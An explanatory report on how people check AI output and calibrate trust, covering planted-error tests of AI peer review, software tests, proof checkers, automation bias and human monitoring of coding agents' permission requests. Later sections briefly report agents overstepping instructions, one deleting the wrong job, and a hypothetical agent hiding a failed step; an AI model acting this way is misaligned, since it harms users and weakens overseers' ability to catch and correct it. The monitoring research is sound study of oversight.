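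Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Some errors were false statements. Others removed something important, such as the sentence explaining how the main measure was calculated. An earlier set of errors had been too easy to find. General AI models and two commercial reviewing tools read the papers between March and June 2026.

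The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors, and a commercial tool called Reviewer3 caught 30. All the general models together caught 91, and adding the commercial tools brought the total to 93, but running the same model three times caught no additional errors.

The models still missed many of the same errors. All nine general model settings in the results missed nine of the 100. If their misses had been unrelated, they would all have missed only about one error in 2,000. A tenth model of the same kind would probably find few of those nine errors.

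All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the authors' statements about registering their plans in advance and reporting all their measures. Without those statements, readers cannot rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. The paper still reads normally, so a checker has to know what should be there to notice that it is missing.

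Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and caught 71 of the planted errors, and all the systems together made 3,641 comments, including duplicates. Many of the other comments may be right, because the original papers had flaws of their own, but someone would have to check them. An AI model decided which comments matched the planted errors, and people checked only some of its decisions. Real papers may also contain a different mix of mistakes.

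GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper, while Refine.ink, the other commercial tool, cost about $50. Refine.ink caught only 57 errors, but it added more to the pool than any other system, so it could be worth buying as a second checker. The reader's time may cost more than either tool.

If the journalist asks a second chatbot that searches the web, it might find The Decoder's summary and repeat the 4%. She would do better to give the chatbot the chapter, ask which group the percentage describes, and then read the passage herself.

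### Recalculating

A reader can check the numbers in an answer by finding the figures they were calculated from and redoing the arithmetic with a calculator, a spreadsheet or a short program. One City participant asked ChatGPT for a worked example of a formula, didn't trust its sums and checked them in a programming tool.

Redoing the calculation would expose the journalist's mistake, and it requires only the chapter that the chatbot cited. In the 27 countries and territories where the survey asked about clicking through, 9% of people used chatbots for news. If 4% of everyone clicks through, they make up 4 ÷ 9, or about 44%, of users, which matches the published 42% allowing for rounding. If only 4% of users clicked through, they would make up less than 0.4% of everyone.

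Redoing a calculation takes a minute or two and catches slips in arithmetic, mixed-up units and percentages of the wrong group, but not a wrong starting figure or an unsuitable formula. For example, a doctor who recalculates a dose using the same wrong measure of kidney function will get the same wrong dose.

### Running tests

Programmers can check code by running it on inputs for which they know the right result. Suppose a chatbot writes a program that decides whether a year is a leap year. A programmer tries 2023 and 2024, and the program gets both right. But if it treats every fourth year as a leap year, it will be wrong about 2100. The two tests missed this error because neither covered the rule for century years.

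Tests are easy to repeat once written, so they suit work that no person could read line by line. In 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a tool for running and preparing JavaScript programs, used an AI model to rewrite it from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust. The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* reports that about 64 copies of the model worked in parallel for 11 days and wrote over a million lines of code. Sumner estimated that a human team would have needed about a year.

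A rewrite like this is unusually easy to test, because the old program supplies the expected results. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about the project, files it under "conformance suites", which are sets of tests that any version of a program should pass. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, also catches many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in the Zig version.

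Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the new version of Bun since June 17. Willison quotes Sumner as saying that it started 10% faster on Linux but "otherwise, barely anyone noticed". This is fairly good evidence that common tasks still work, but much weaker evidence about rare inputs or security holes, which users might not notice for years. Anthropic also owns Bun and makes the model, and Sumner discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that he works there.

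Tests can also contain the same mistake as the code. If one model writes both and treats every fourth year as a leap year, it may write a test that wrongly counts 2100 as one. The faulty program will then pass. Tests from an older program or an official standard avoid this problem, though they may have gaps too.

### Checking proofs by machine

In mathematics, a proof checker such as the widely used Lean can go further than a finite list of tests. The user must write the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small central program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules. The check is the same whether a professor or a chatbot wrote the proof, so a reader who trusts Lean doesn't have to trust the author.

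A proof checker such as Lean catches gaps in reasoning that a human referee might miss, but it does not show that the formal theorem means what its author says it means. For example, Lean's main mathematical library defines 1 divided by 0 as 0, because it is convenient for every division to have a result. Lean will therefore accept x = 0 as proof that some number satisfies 1/x = 0, although in ordinary mathematics no number does. Someone still has to read the definitions and the theorem statement, and check that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions.

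Writing a proof in Lean can take far longer than writing it for human readers, but it usually leaves people much less to check. Lean checks the proof, so people only need to check the statement of the theorem, which may take a few lines even when the proof takes thousands.

Many judgements cannot be checked against a standard like the old Bun or Lean's rules. A program can confirm that every quotation in a summary appears in the original paper, but not that the summary is fair. Even with the corrected figure, the journalist must decide whether 42% is high or low, and whether people's accounts of their own habits are good enough to print. Sumner's tests can compare the new Bun with the old one, but they cannot measure how easily his colleagues will maintain a million lines they did not write.

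## How experience changes a user's trust

When the woman with the washing machine finds that the chatbot has named the wrong pump, she will probably look up its next recommendation too. If she finds no mistakes for months, she will check less often. Her trust changes in a loop. She acts on the chatbot's answers, discovers some of the errors, revises her estimate of how often it is wrong, and checks later answers more or less as a result. But many errors never come to light, so her estimate can be too low.

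### How many errors a user sees

Suppose the chatbot is wrong at a rate e, and the user checks a share k of its answers without knowing which are wrong. A check finds an error, if there is one, with chance d. Errors in the answers she doesn't check sometimes surface by themselves, with chance s, as when a pump arrives and doesn't fit. She then sees an error in this share of all answers:

e × (k × d + (1 − k) × s).

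If e is 0.10, k is 0.2, d is 0.6 and s is 0.1, this comes to 0.10 × (0.12 + 0.08) = 0.02. The chatbot is wrong one time in ten, but she sees a mistake only one time in fifty.

Under the decision rule, her estimate that 2% of answers are wrong makes a check seem worth only £1.20. A check costs £2, so she stops checking. She then sees only the errors that surface by themselves, in 1% of answers, which makes a check seem worth just 60p. This appears to confirm that she was right to stop, although each check would still be worth £6.

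The loop can also settle at the other extreme, with a person checking every answer. That person sees errors 6% of the time, values a check at £3.60 and keeps checking. With these figures, people who start out checking more than about 47% of answers see enough errors to continue, while people who start below that drift towards checking nothing. Two people with the same chatbot and costs could therefore end up with opposite habits. This may be one reason why so many participants in the browsing logs collected by Yazan and colleagues checked either every answer or none.

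All of this assumes that the user counts every answer as a success unless she sees an error in it. She would do better to count only the answers she checked. She finds errors in 6% of those, which is enough to justify checking. If she knew that her checks miss four errors in ten, she could calculate the true rate of 10%. This works only if the answers she checks are typical. Someone who checks only suspicious answers will find more errors than average.

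Luck also affects a user's trust. If 10% of answers are wrong and she notices one error in five, her first 50 answers will contain about five errors, but there is a 36% chance that she will notice none of them.

### What calibrated trust requires

In 2004, Lee and See reviewed research on people who worked with autopilots, factory controllers and navigation aids in *Trust in automation*. They noted that people may monitor a machine less once they trust it, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. People who distrust a machine don't use it, so they have little chance to find out that it works.

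Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do, and resolution as how finely trust distinguishes between levels of ability. Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of questions about capital cities right and 65% of questions about drug doses. A user who expects 82% and 78% is right on average, but her resolution is poor, and she will rely too much on its answers about doses. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole machine over its whole history. Calibrated trust on a particular task requires all three.

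Three kinds of information can help users decide how much to trust a machine. Performance information is its record of successes and failures. Process information is about how it works, such as whether a chatbot looked anything up before answering. Purpose information is about what its designers built it to do. New users have no record to go on, so they may begin with faith in the machine's purpose. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators who had read a description of a machine's purpose started with a high level of this faith.

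### Learning with and without feedback

A record of performance is useful only if the user finds out which answers were right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and facts. The questions were hard, and an earlier group had got only 47% right. Participants then discussed five of them with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for the right option in all of the early conversations, half of them or none.

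When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with a previously helpful assistant 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unhelpful assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. The researchers treat the two assistants as equally persuasive in that case.

In terms of the formula, feedback after every conversation makes all errors visible. Without it, participants could spot errors only by reasoning, because the instructions told them not to look anything up. The result also makes it more likely that feedback, not just money, helped people with Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

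Even with feedback, participants were fairly poor at matching their trust to how accurate the assistant had been. In the first experiment, with 123 students, trust in an assistant that had been right half the time was not statistically significantly different from trust in one that had always been wrong. Participants had only four conversations to judge from, and the groups were small. The assistant also argued for wrong answers on purpose, which ordinary chatbots seldom do.

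In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) examined how much each piece of feedback changes people's trust in an AI system. They reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people did ten tasks in each of three areas: grammar, travel planning and questions about images. For each task, participants saw the system's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right and rated how likely the system was to be right in future.

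The researchers compared these ratings with a statistical benchmark. If someone starts with an estimate p₀ that carries as much weight as S earlier answers, then after c right answers and f wrong ones the estimate should be

(S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f).

By the benchmark, a person who starts at 80%, with S equal to 10, should drop to about 73% after one wrong answer but rise only to about 82% after one right answer. On average, participants' ratings moved about half as far as the benchmark. But 67% of the ratings did not move at all, and the rest moved almost as far as the benchmark.

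Somebody may learn from an answer without changing their rating, because the correct change after a right answer may be only a point or two, and people like round numbers. These participants also got feedback on every answer, which chatbot users rarely get.

### Early errors and late errors

The timing of errors can matter as well as their number. Lee and See report that when a machine is unreliable at first, people continue to trust and use it less even after it improves. Trust holds up better when a machine starts well and then gets worse. The loop offers an explanation for both patterns. People don't see a machine improve if they gave up on it early, and once they have stopped checking it, they don't notice it getting worse.

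Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the AI assistant from the start, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Good performance did not gradually build trust, perhaps because trust was already high. Seeing an error early may therefore help chatbot users, provided they don't abandon a useful tool over it.

Predictable faults damage trust less than unpredictable ones. In the studies that Lee and See reviewed, a small fault with unpredictable effects lowered trust more than a large but constant one, because operators could learn to work around the constant fault. A chatbot that always gets time zones wrong would be easier to work with than one that occasionally makes up a drug dose.

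### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. This tendency to trust a computer's advice less than its record deserves is called algorithm aversion. Lee and See had similarly described how people who expected a machine to be perfect stopped using it once they found that it was not.

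Logg and colleagues reported the opposite tendency in 2019 and named it algorithm appreciation. Their participants gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are compatible, because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes and Logg's mostly had not. People may start out favouring the machine and then judge its errors harshly.

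The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues partly supports this. With feedback, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, so seeing the AI's record did not produce a general aversion to it. But a mixed record, compared with a consistently good one, hurt the AI advisers more than the human ones. The AI may also simply have argued better, so the 18-point gap is not a clean measure of what people think of machines.

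Many people report no loss of trust after seeing errors. Among the chatbot users whom Ryser and colleagues surveyed, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small drop and 31% a large one. Unchanged trust can be reasonable if the user already had doubts, as did one respondent who had been "very skeptical from the beginning".

### When ability is uneven or the model changes

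An error on one task is good evidence about another task only if the same weakness affects both. Factory operators seem to have taken this into account. When one automatic controller developed a fault, their trust in similar but independent controllers did not fall. This is harder with a chatbot, because it answers questions about pumps, poems and drug doses in the same window and the same confident style.

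Some people generalise widely from one error. One respondent to a survey by Ryser and colleagues wrote, after seeing a sample hallucination, that "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Biswas and colleagues suggest that users may also carry high expectations from one task to a very different one, but their analysis does not test this. A user can avoid both mistakes by keeping a rough, separate tally for each kind of task, though each tally will be based on fewer answers.

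An update causes the same problem over time, because the user's record describes the old model. Suppose the woman has seen 4 errors in 200 answers, or 2%. An update then triples the true error rate on her questions from 10% to 30%. Her habits stay the same, so she now sees errors in 6% of answers. After 50 more answers she will have seen about 3 more errors, making 7 in 250, or 2.8%, and a check on the £100 pump still won't seem worthwhile. If she had started a new count after the update, she would have estimated 6% and resumed checking. An improvement shows up just as slowly in a combined record, so she might keep making checks that are no longer worthwhile.

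There is little direct evidence on how users respond to model updates. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The longest one in a thousand runs went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. This would fit users who extend their trust gradually instead of reassessing each new model, but Anthropic was also steadily improving the product and gaining users.

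### Months of use

Most experiments on trust last less than an hour. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes an exception, a field study in which Kahr and colleagues found that logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time despite recognising its imperfections. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a three-wave survey, suggests that participants' trust may have moved towards overreliance on AI for complex technical tasks.

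Anthropic's logs cover far more people. By default, Claude Code asked for permission before each action, but users could switch to approving everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

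Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder is less impressed and points out that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Their interruption rate nearly doubled, but they still let more than nine turns in ten run uninterrupted. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with catching errors. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help.

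Experience may not have caused these differences. Experienced users may take on harder projects, which need more input, and some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people discovering the setting. Those who disliked the agent may have left before reaching 750 sessions. Anthropic (2026) raises the same problem about its chatbot, Claude, in its March Economic Index report. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had conversations that Claude rated successful about 5 percentage points more often than newer users did. The gap was about 3 points when the company compared people doing the same narrow tasks. The longer-term users may have learned from practice, or early adopters may have been more skilled to begin with.

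Logs also can't show whether users were wise to loosen their control. One programmer may approve everything because she has learned from long experience that the agent rarely fails on her kind of work, and because she can undo any damage. Another may leave an identical log because he stopped looking and so stopped seeing errors. To tell them apart, someone would need to know how often the agent was wrong and how much harm its errors did.

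Programmers are probably less exposed to the loop than most users, since faulty code often crashes or fails a test, which makes s fairly high. But measures of success are imperfect even for code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, counts passing tests, saved code or a user's explicit approval as evidence that a session succeeded. If a user accepts faulty code and thanks the agent, the session could therefore be counted as a success. The company doesn't observe whether anyone later used the code or threw it away.

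Approval rates also don't show whether users refuse the right requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. A user who refused exactly the 3% of requests that were dangerous would have the same approval rate as one who refused 3% at random.

Planting errors can measure how many mistakes people catch, which approval rates can't show. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with an AI agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which could reflect growing trust or fading attention. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and Anthropic published the figures to promote an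 automated replacement for manual approval.

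## Why people miss rare errors when they monitor machines

The testers in Anthropic's experiment knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and most still approved a clearly dangerous command. They could have done so without believing the agent was infallible. People can know that a machine sometimes fails and still miss a failure when it happens, because noticing it takes attention, which is hard to sustain when almost everything on the screen is fine.

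### The operator of an automatic plant

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem for people who supervise automatic control systems in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. It argues that the more advanced such a system is, the more may depend on the person in charge of it.

Designers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable. They automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operators with the harder ones, including handling rare faults that nobody planned for.

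Operators who only watch a process for years get out of practice and may end up controlling it like beginners. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct.

The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency has no time for that.

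Between emergencies the operator's job is to watch, which people do badly. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. Citing his work, Bainbridge concludes that even highly motivated people cannot usefully watch something for more than about half an hour when little happens. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants tried to keep operators alert by making them log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

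Even an alert operator may be unable to tell whether a machine's decisions are right. Plants use automatic controllers because they decide faster than a person and take more into account. Bainbridge calls monitoring them an impossible task, because the operator can't redo the decisions in time and can only ask whether they look acceptable.

That argument is too strong for much of what people now check. A suggested dose stays on the screen while the doctor looks it up, unlike a factory process, which keeps moving while the operator thinks. Checking can also be much easier than doing the work, as with a formal proof. The argument fits agents better, because they keep acting while their supervisor tries to understand what they have done.

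Careful monitoring also adds work. Bainbridge mentions a study in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operators still made every decision themselves and had to check the computer as well.

### Four ways that monitoring fails

Suppose a clerk supervises an agent that pays a company's invoices and flags doubtful ones. Human factors researchers have names for four things that could go wrong:

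| Problem | What happens | The clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | The person monitors less because the machine has usually worked | Stops opening invoices after 400 correct payments, and misses a duplicate that the agent failed to flag |
| Automation bias | The person follows the machine over other available evidence | Pays an invoice that the agent marked as safe, despite a letter saying that the supplier has closed |
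| Vigilance decrement | The person keeps watching but detects less as time passes | Looks at every invoice, but notices fewer problems after an hour |
| Out-of-the-loop problem | The person cannot take over well because they have not been following the work | Has to finish a batch after the agent stops, without knowing which payments have gone out |

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish the complacency revealed when a machine fails to give advice from the automation bias triggered when it gives wrong advice, in both cases after a long run of good performance.

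The causes are harder to separate in practice. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. They may have been tired, or they may have stopped looking because the earlier requests were harmless.

Tiredness is probably not the whole explanation. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) points out that in classic vigilance experiments the signal appears only briefly, whereas a medical image stays until the reader moves on. A permission request also stays until someone answers it, so the testers could have taken longer over it.

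### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if the targets are no harder to see. Researchers call this the prevalence effect and explain it with signal detection theory.

The theory assumes that each item gives the checker an impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong items look more suspicious on average, but some errors look fine and some correct items look odd. In the simplest version, the impressions of wrong items and of correct items each follow a bell curve, with the same spread. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The decision criterion is how suspicious an item must look before the checker rejects it.

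A checker with a given d′ can catch more errors only by lowering the criterion, which also means rejecting more good items. If zero on the scale of suspicion is halfway between the two averages, the criterion that minimises the total cost of mistakes is

criterion = ln[(1 − p) / (p × R)] / d′,

where p is the share of items that are wrong, and R is the cost of missing an error divided by the cost of a false alarm, which here means rejecting a good item. With d′ fixed at 2, an ideal checker would do as follows:

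| Share of items wrong | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Best criterion | Errors caught | Good items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 2% | Equal | 1.95 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 10 times | 0.79 | 58% | 3.6% |
| 2% | 49 times | 0 | 84% | 16% |

If 20 of 1,000 letters are wrong, a checker who keeps the criterion at zero will catch about 17 of them but also reject about 156 good ones. Moving the criterion to 1.95 lowers the catch to about 3 but cuts total mistakes from about 159 to 18. Accepting every letter unread would produce 20 mistakes, so if missing a wrong letter is as bad as rejecting a good one, the ideal checker is barely better than no checker.

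Missing most errors can therefore be the best policy for someone who considers misses and false alarms equally bad, but it is a poor one when a miss could kill a patient and a false alarm wastes five minutes. The bottom row of the table shows that a high enough penalty for misses completely cancels the effect of rarity but also causes many more false alarms.

### How closely people follow the theory

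People shift in the direction the theory predicts, but in the experiment that first drew psychologists' attention to the effect, they shifted less than predicted. Misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). An ideal observer who missed 7% of common targets would miss about 53% of rare ones if misses and false alarms were equally bad.

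Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications, on tasks ranging from finding letters to reading medical images. Rarity raised people's criterion by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, and had no reliable effect on d′. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report more extreme results, and the team could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

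The effect also appears in hospitals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 images with cancer and 50 without to a breast screening service's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the images showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during ordinary screening. The images were the same both times, so harder cases cannot explain the difference, though radiologists may have read more carefully in a special session.

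People looking for errors have to decide when to stop as well as what counts as suspicious. When they seldom find any, they tend to stop sooner, and may then miss an error because they never looked at it.

Feedback makes the prevalence effect worse, even though it helped people recognise a bad AI assistant in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in the criterion when people learned after every item whether they had been right. If errors are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In both cases people learn how often errors occur, but when errors are rare, knowing this makes them less inclined to report one.

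Changing the rewards can help, as the theory predicts. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that reward diminished the prevalence effect. False feedback works too. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which people found more real targets after researchers told them they had missed targets when there were none. Staff would probably find out if an employer did this for long.

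### Radiologists with a wrong suggestion in front of them

Automation bias does not require errors to be rare. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the results:

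| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of these images wrong. The table probably exaggerates the harm, since correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the middle column. The researchers also made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice. A real product might be wrong much less often.

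A later study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), had nine readers look at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, where there were none. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With so few readings, the last result is weak evidence that false marks don't affect experts, especially given the mammography study.

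These mistakes were false alarms, so automation bias can make people report problems that aren't there as well as miss real ones. The inexperienced readers needed to be more suspicious of the AI, so a warning to be more suspicious of the scan would not have helped them.

Researchers can also overcount automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee doctors assessed breast images using risk estimates from a language model. Any answer that matched the model's wrong suggestion counted as automation bias. But some trainees might have made the same mistake unaided, as people do with the bat-and-ball puzzle.

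### Approving an agent's steps or watching its work

Claude Code users have to find rare errors under poor conditions when they review permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from earlier in 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. In the company's August figures, the share was 97%. The rise may not be real, because the two figures may cover different users and commands. Anthropic calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue".

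The planted commands are better evidence of how carefully people check than either figure is. Suppose the testers refused 3% of harmless commands, the same rate at which ordinary users refuse requests overall. A checker with that refusal rate and a d′ of 2 would catch about 55% of dangerous commands. The testers caught 13.6%, which corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.8. On this rough estimate, their main problem was that they could barely tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, perhaps because many of them weren't reading. A high criterion mattered less.

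Habit may contribute. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) notes that people who repeatedly report no target can become biased towards that response and give it too quickly. Clicking "approve" fifty times in a row could have the same effect.

Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval, according to Anthropic. Many of these rejections may reflect a preference for another approach, so the figure does not measure how often users catch errors. But it suggests that the same people will read a request and object to it when it gives them something to consider.

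A supervisor can let the agent run and watch for trouble instead of approving each step. This avoids repeated interruptions, but the log may contain hundreds of actions, and a harmful one may look routine. Anthropic describes an incident in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Someone reading the log would see an ordinary deletion unless they knew the name of the right job. The supervisor may also see an action only after it has happened.

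Approval therefore makes most sense for the few actions that are hard to undo, while watching is enough for those the user can reverse. Claude Code's automatic mode partly follows this division. It lets the agent edit files within a project freely, because version control software records the changes for later review. A second model checks riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

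This automatic checker also makes mistakes. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, but let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic says the checker should not replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

The arrangement also puts the user in the position of Bainbridge's operator. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user. By then the user may not have looked at the work for an hour, and the remaining problem is one the software could not resolve. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a stopped coding agent can usually wait while the user reads what happened.

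### When people monitor well

People monitor machines better when errors are easy to see. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until nobody can bring the process back under control. An agent that works around a failed step without reporting it could hide a problem in the same way.

Making errors more visible raises d′. When 2% of items are wrong and misses and false alarms are equally bad, an ideal checker catches 17% of the errors at a d′ of 2. At a d′ of 3, it catches 58% and rejects well under 1% of good items. If misses are instead ten times as bad as false alarms, the checker also catches 58% of the errors at a d′ of 2, but it raises many more false alarms.

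Errors are also easier to catch when they are more frequent. An organisation can use software to sort its work so that human readers get a pile with more errors. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) warns that such sorting may change radiologists' threshold for flagging a scan without their noticing. The change should help them find cancers in the high-risk pile, but cancers in the other pile will be rarer and so easier to miss.

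Another way is to plant errors. Airports in many countries do this with Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested probe trials on students looking for a letter T among Ls. One display in ten contained a T. Adding 50 displays with a T to 250 ordinary ones, and pointing out the added T afterwards, helped the students find more of the real Ts. In a later experiment with two possible targets, T and O, adding displays with planted targets raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms.

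The benefit did not extend to unfamiliar errors. When the researchers planted only one of the two letters, the students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often, which may explain this result. An office that plants invented references in its correspondence may therefore train its staff to find invented references, but not real ones that a chatbot has misread.

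The students also saw many planted targets. In the first experiment, one display in six contained a planted target, which raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. A company that planted permission requests at the same rate would give its users a fifth more requests to answer. A lower rate would add less work, but it might not work as well.

Evidence from medicine is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over double screening, in which two people examine each image. Double screening takes a second reader's time, and Becker and colleagues note that experiments have given conflicting results on whether it reduces the prevalence effect. Several remedies that don't need a second reader have failed, including a forced delay before people can answer and a live display of the areas they haven't looked at.

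Bainbridge also warns against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because operators will stop trusting the computer. Airport screening largely avoids this problem by telling screeners that an image was a test as soon as they find it. Anthropic's experiment changed only the text of the request, so approving the dangerous command did no damage. A company could plant commands the same way and tell users immediately afterwards, so they don't blame the agent for an error it didn't make.

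## What knowledge and training contribute, and how skill is lost

Planting errors in people's work mostly trains them to find more errors of the same kind. To catch an unfamiliar one, they need knowledge that they can apply to a new case. At least three kinds could help the doctor who asked a chatbot about cefepime:

| Knowledge of | Step of checking it mainly improves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | Noticing a problem, and judging what a check turns up | She sees that the dose looks high for failing kidneys |
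| How AI systems fail | Choosing a method | She opens the cited article instead of asking the chatbot whether it is sure |
| How to investigate a source | Searching, and judging what the search turns up | She finds out who runs a website before reading its advice |

The evidence is strongest for knowledge of the subject. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer to AI more when its output is hard to verify.

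Expertise seems to help less with underreliance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, and half of the doctors could consult a language model. The median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model may have rejected its good suggestions or asked questions that didn't elicit them.

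Students can make the same mistake. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) examined students' conversations with ChatGPT about quiz problems. In 46 attempts (14.6%), students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly, and in 13 (4.1%) they followed an incorrect suggestion and answered wrongly. These are shares of all attempts, and ChatGPT may have given more good advice than bad, so the figures don't show that students were worse at accepting good advice than at rejecting bad advice.

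Many people know that AI makes mistakes. In a survey by Ryser and colleagues, 82% of chatbot users had heard of hallucinations. But this knowledge is too vague to help anyone choose how to check an answer. It is more useful to know that a chatbot may misread a real article or change its answer to agree with the user.

Such knowledge also goes out of date. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) reviewed a test of people's knowledge of AI and found questions that newer systems had made outdated. One depended on humans being better than AI at proving theorems, and another on humans being better at understanding irony.

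### Lessons in lateral reading

The fact checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's study outperformed historians, who spend their careers judging documents. Knowing how to investigate a website therefore seems partly separate from other expertise, and several trials have tested whether schools can teach it.

In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2021), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues trained high school teachers in an American city to give six one-hour lessons over three months as part of a required government course. The 271 students who took the lessons improved significantly more at judging online material than 228 students in ordinary classes.

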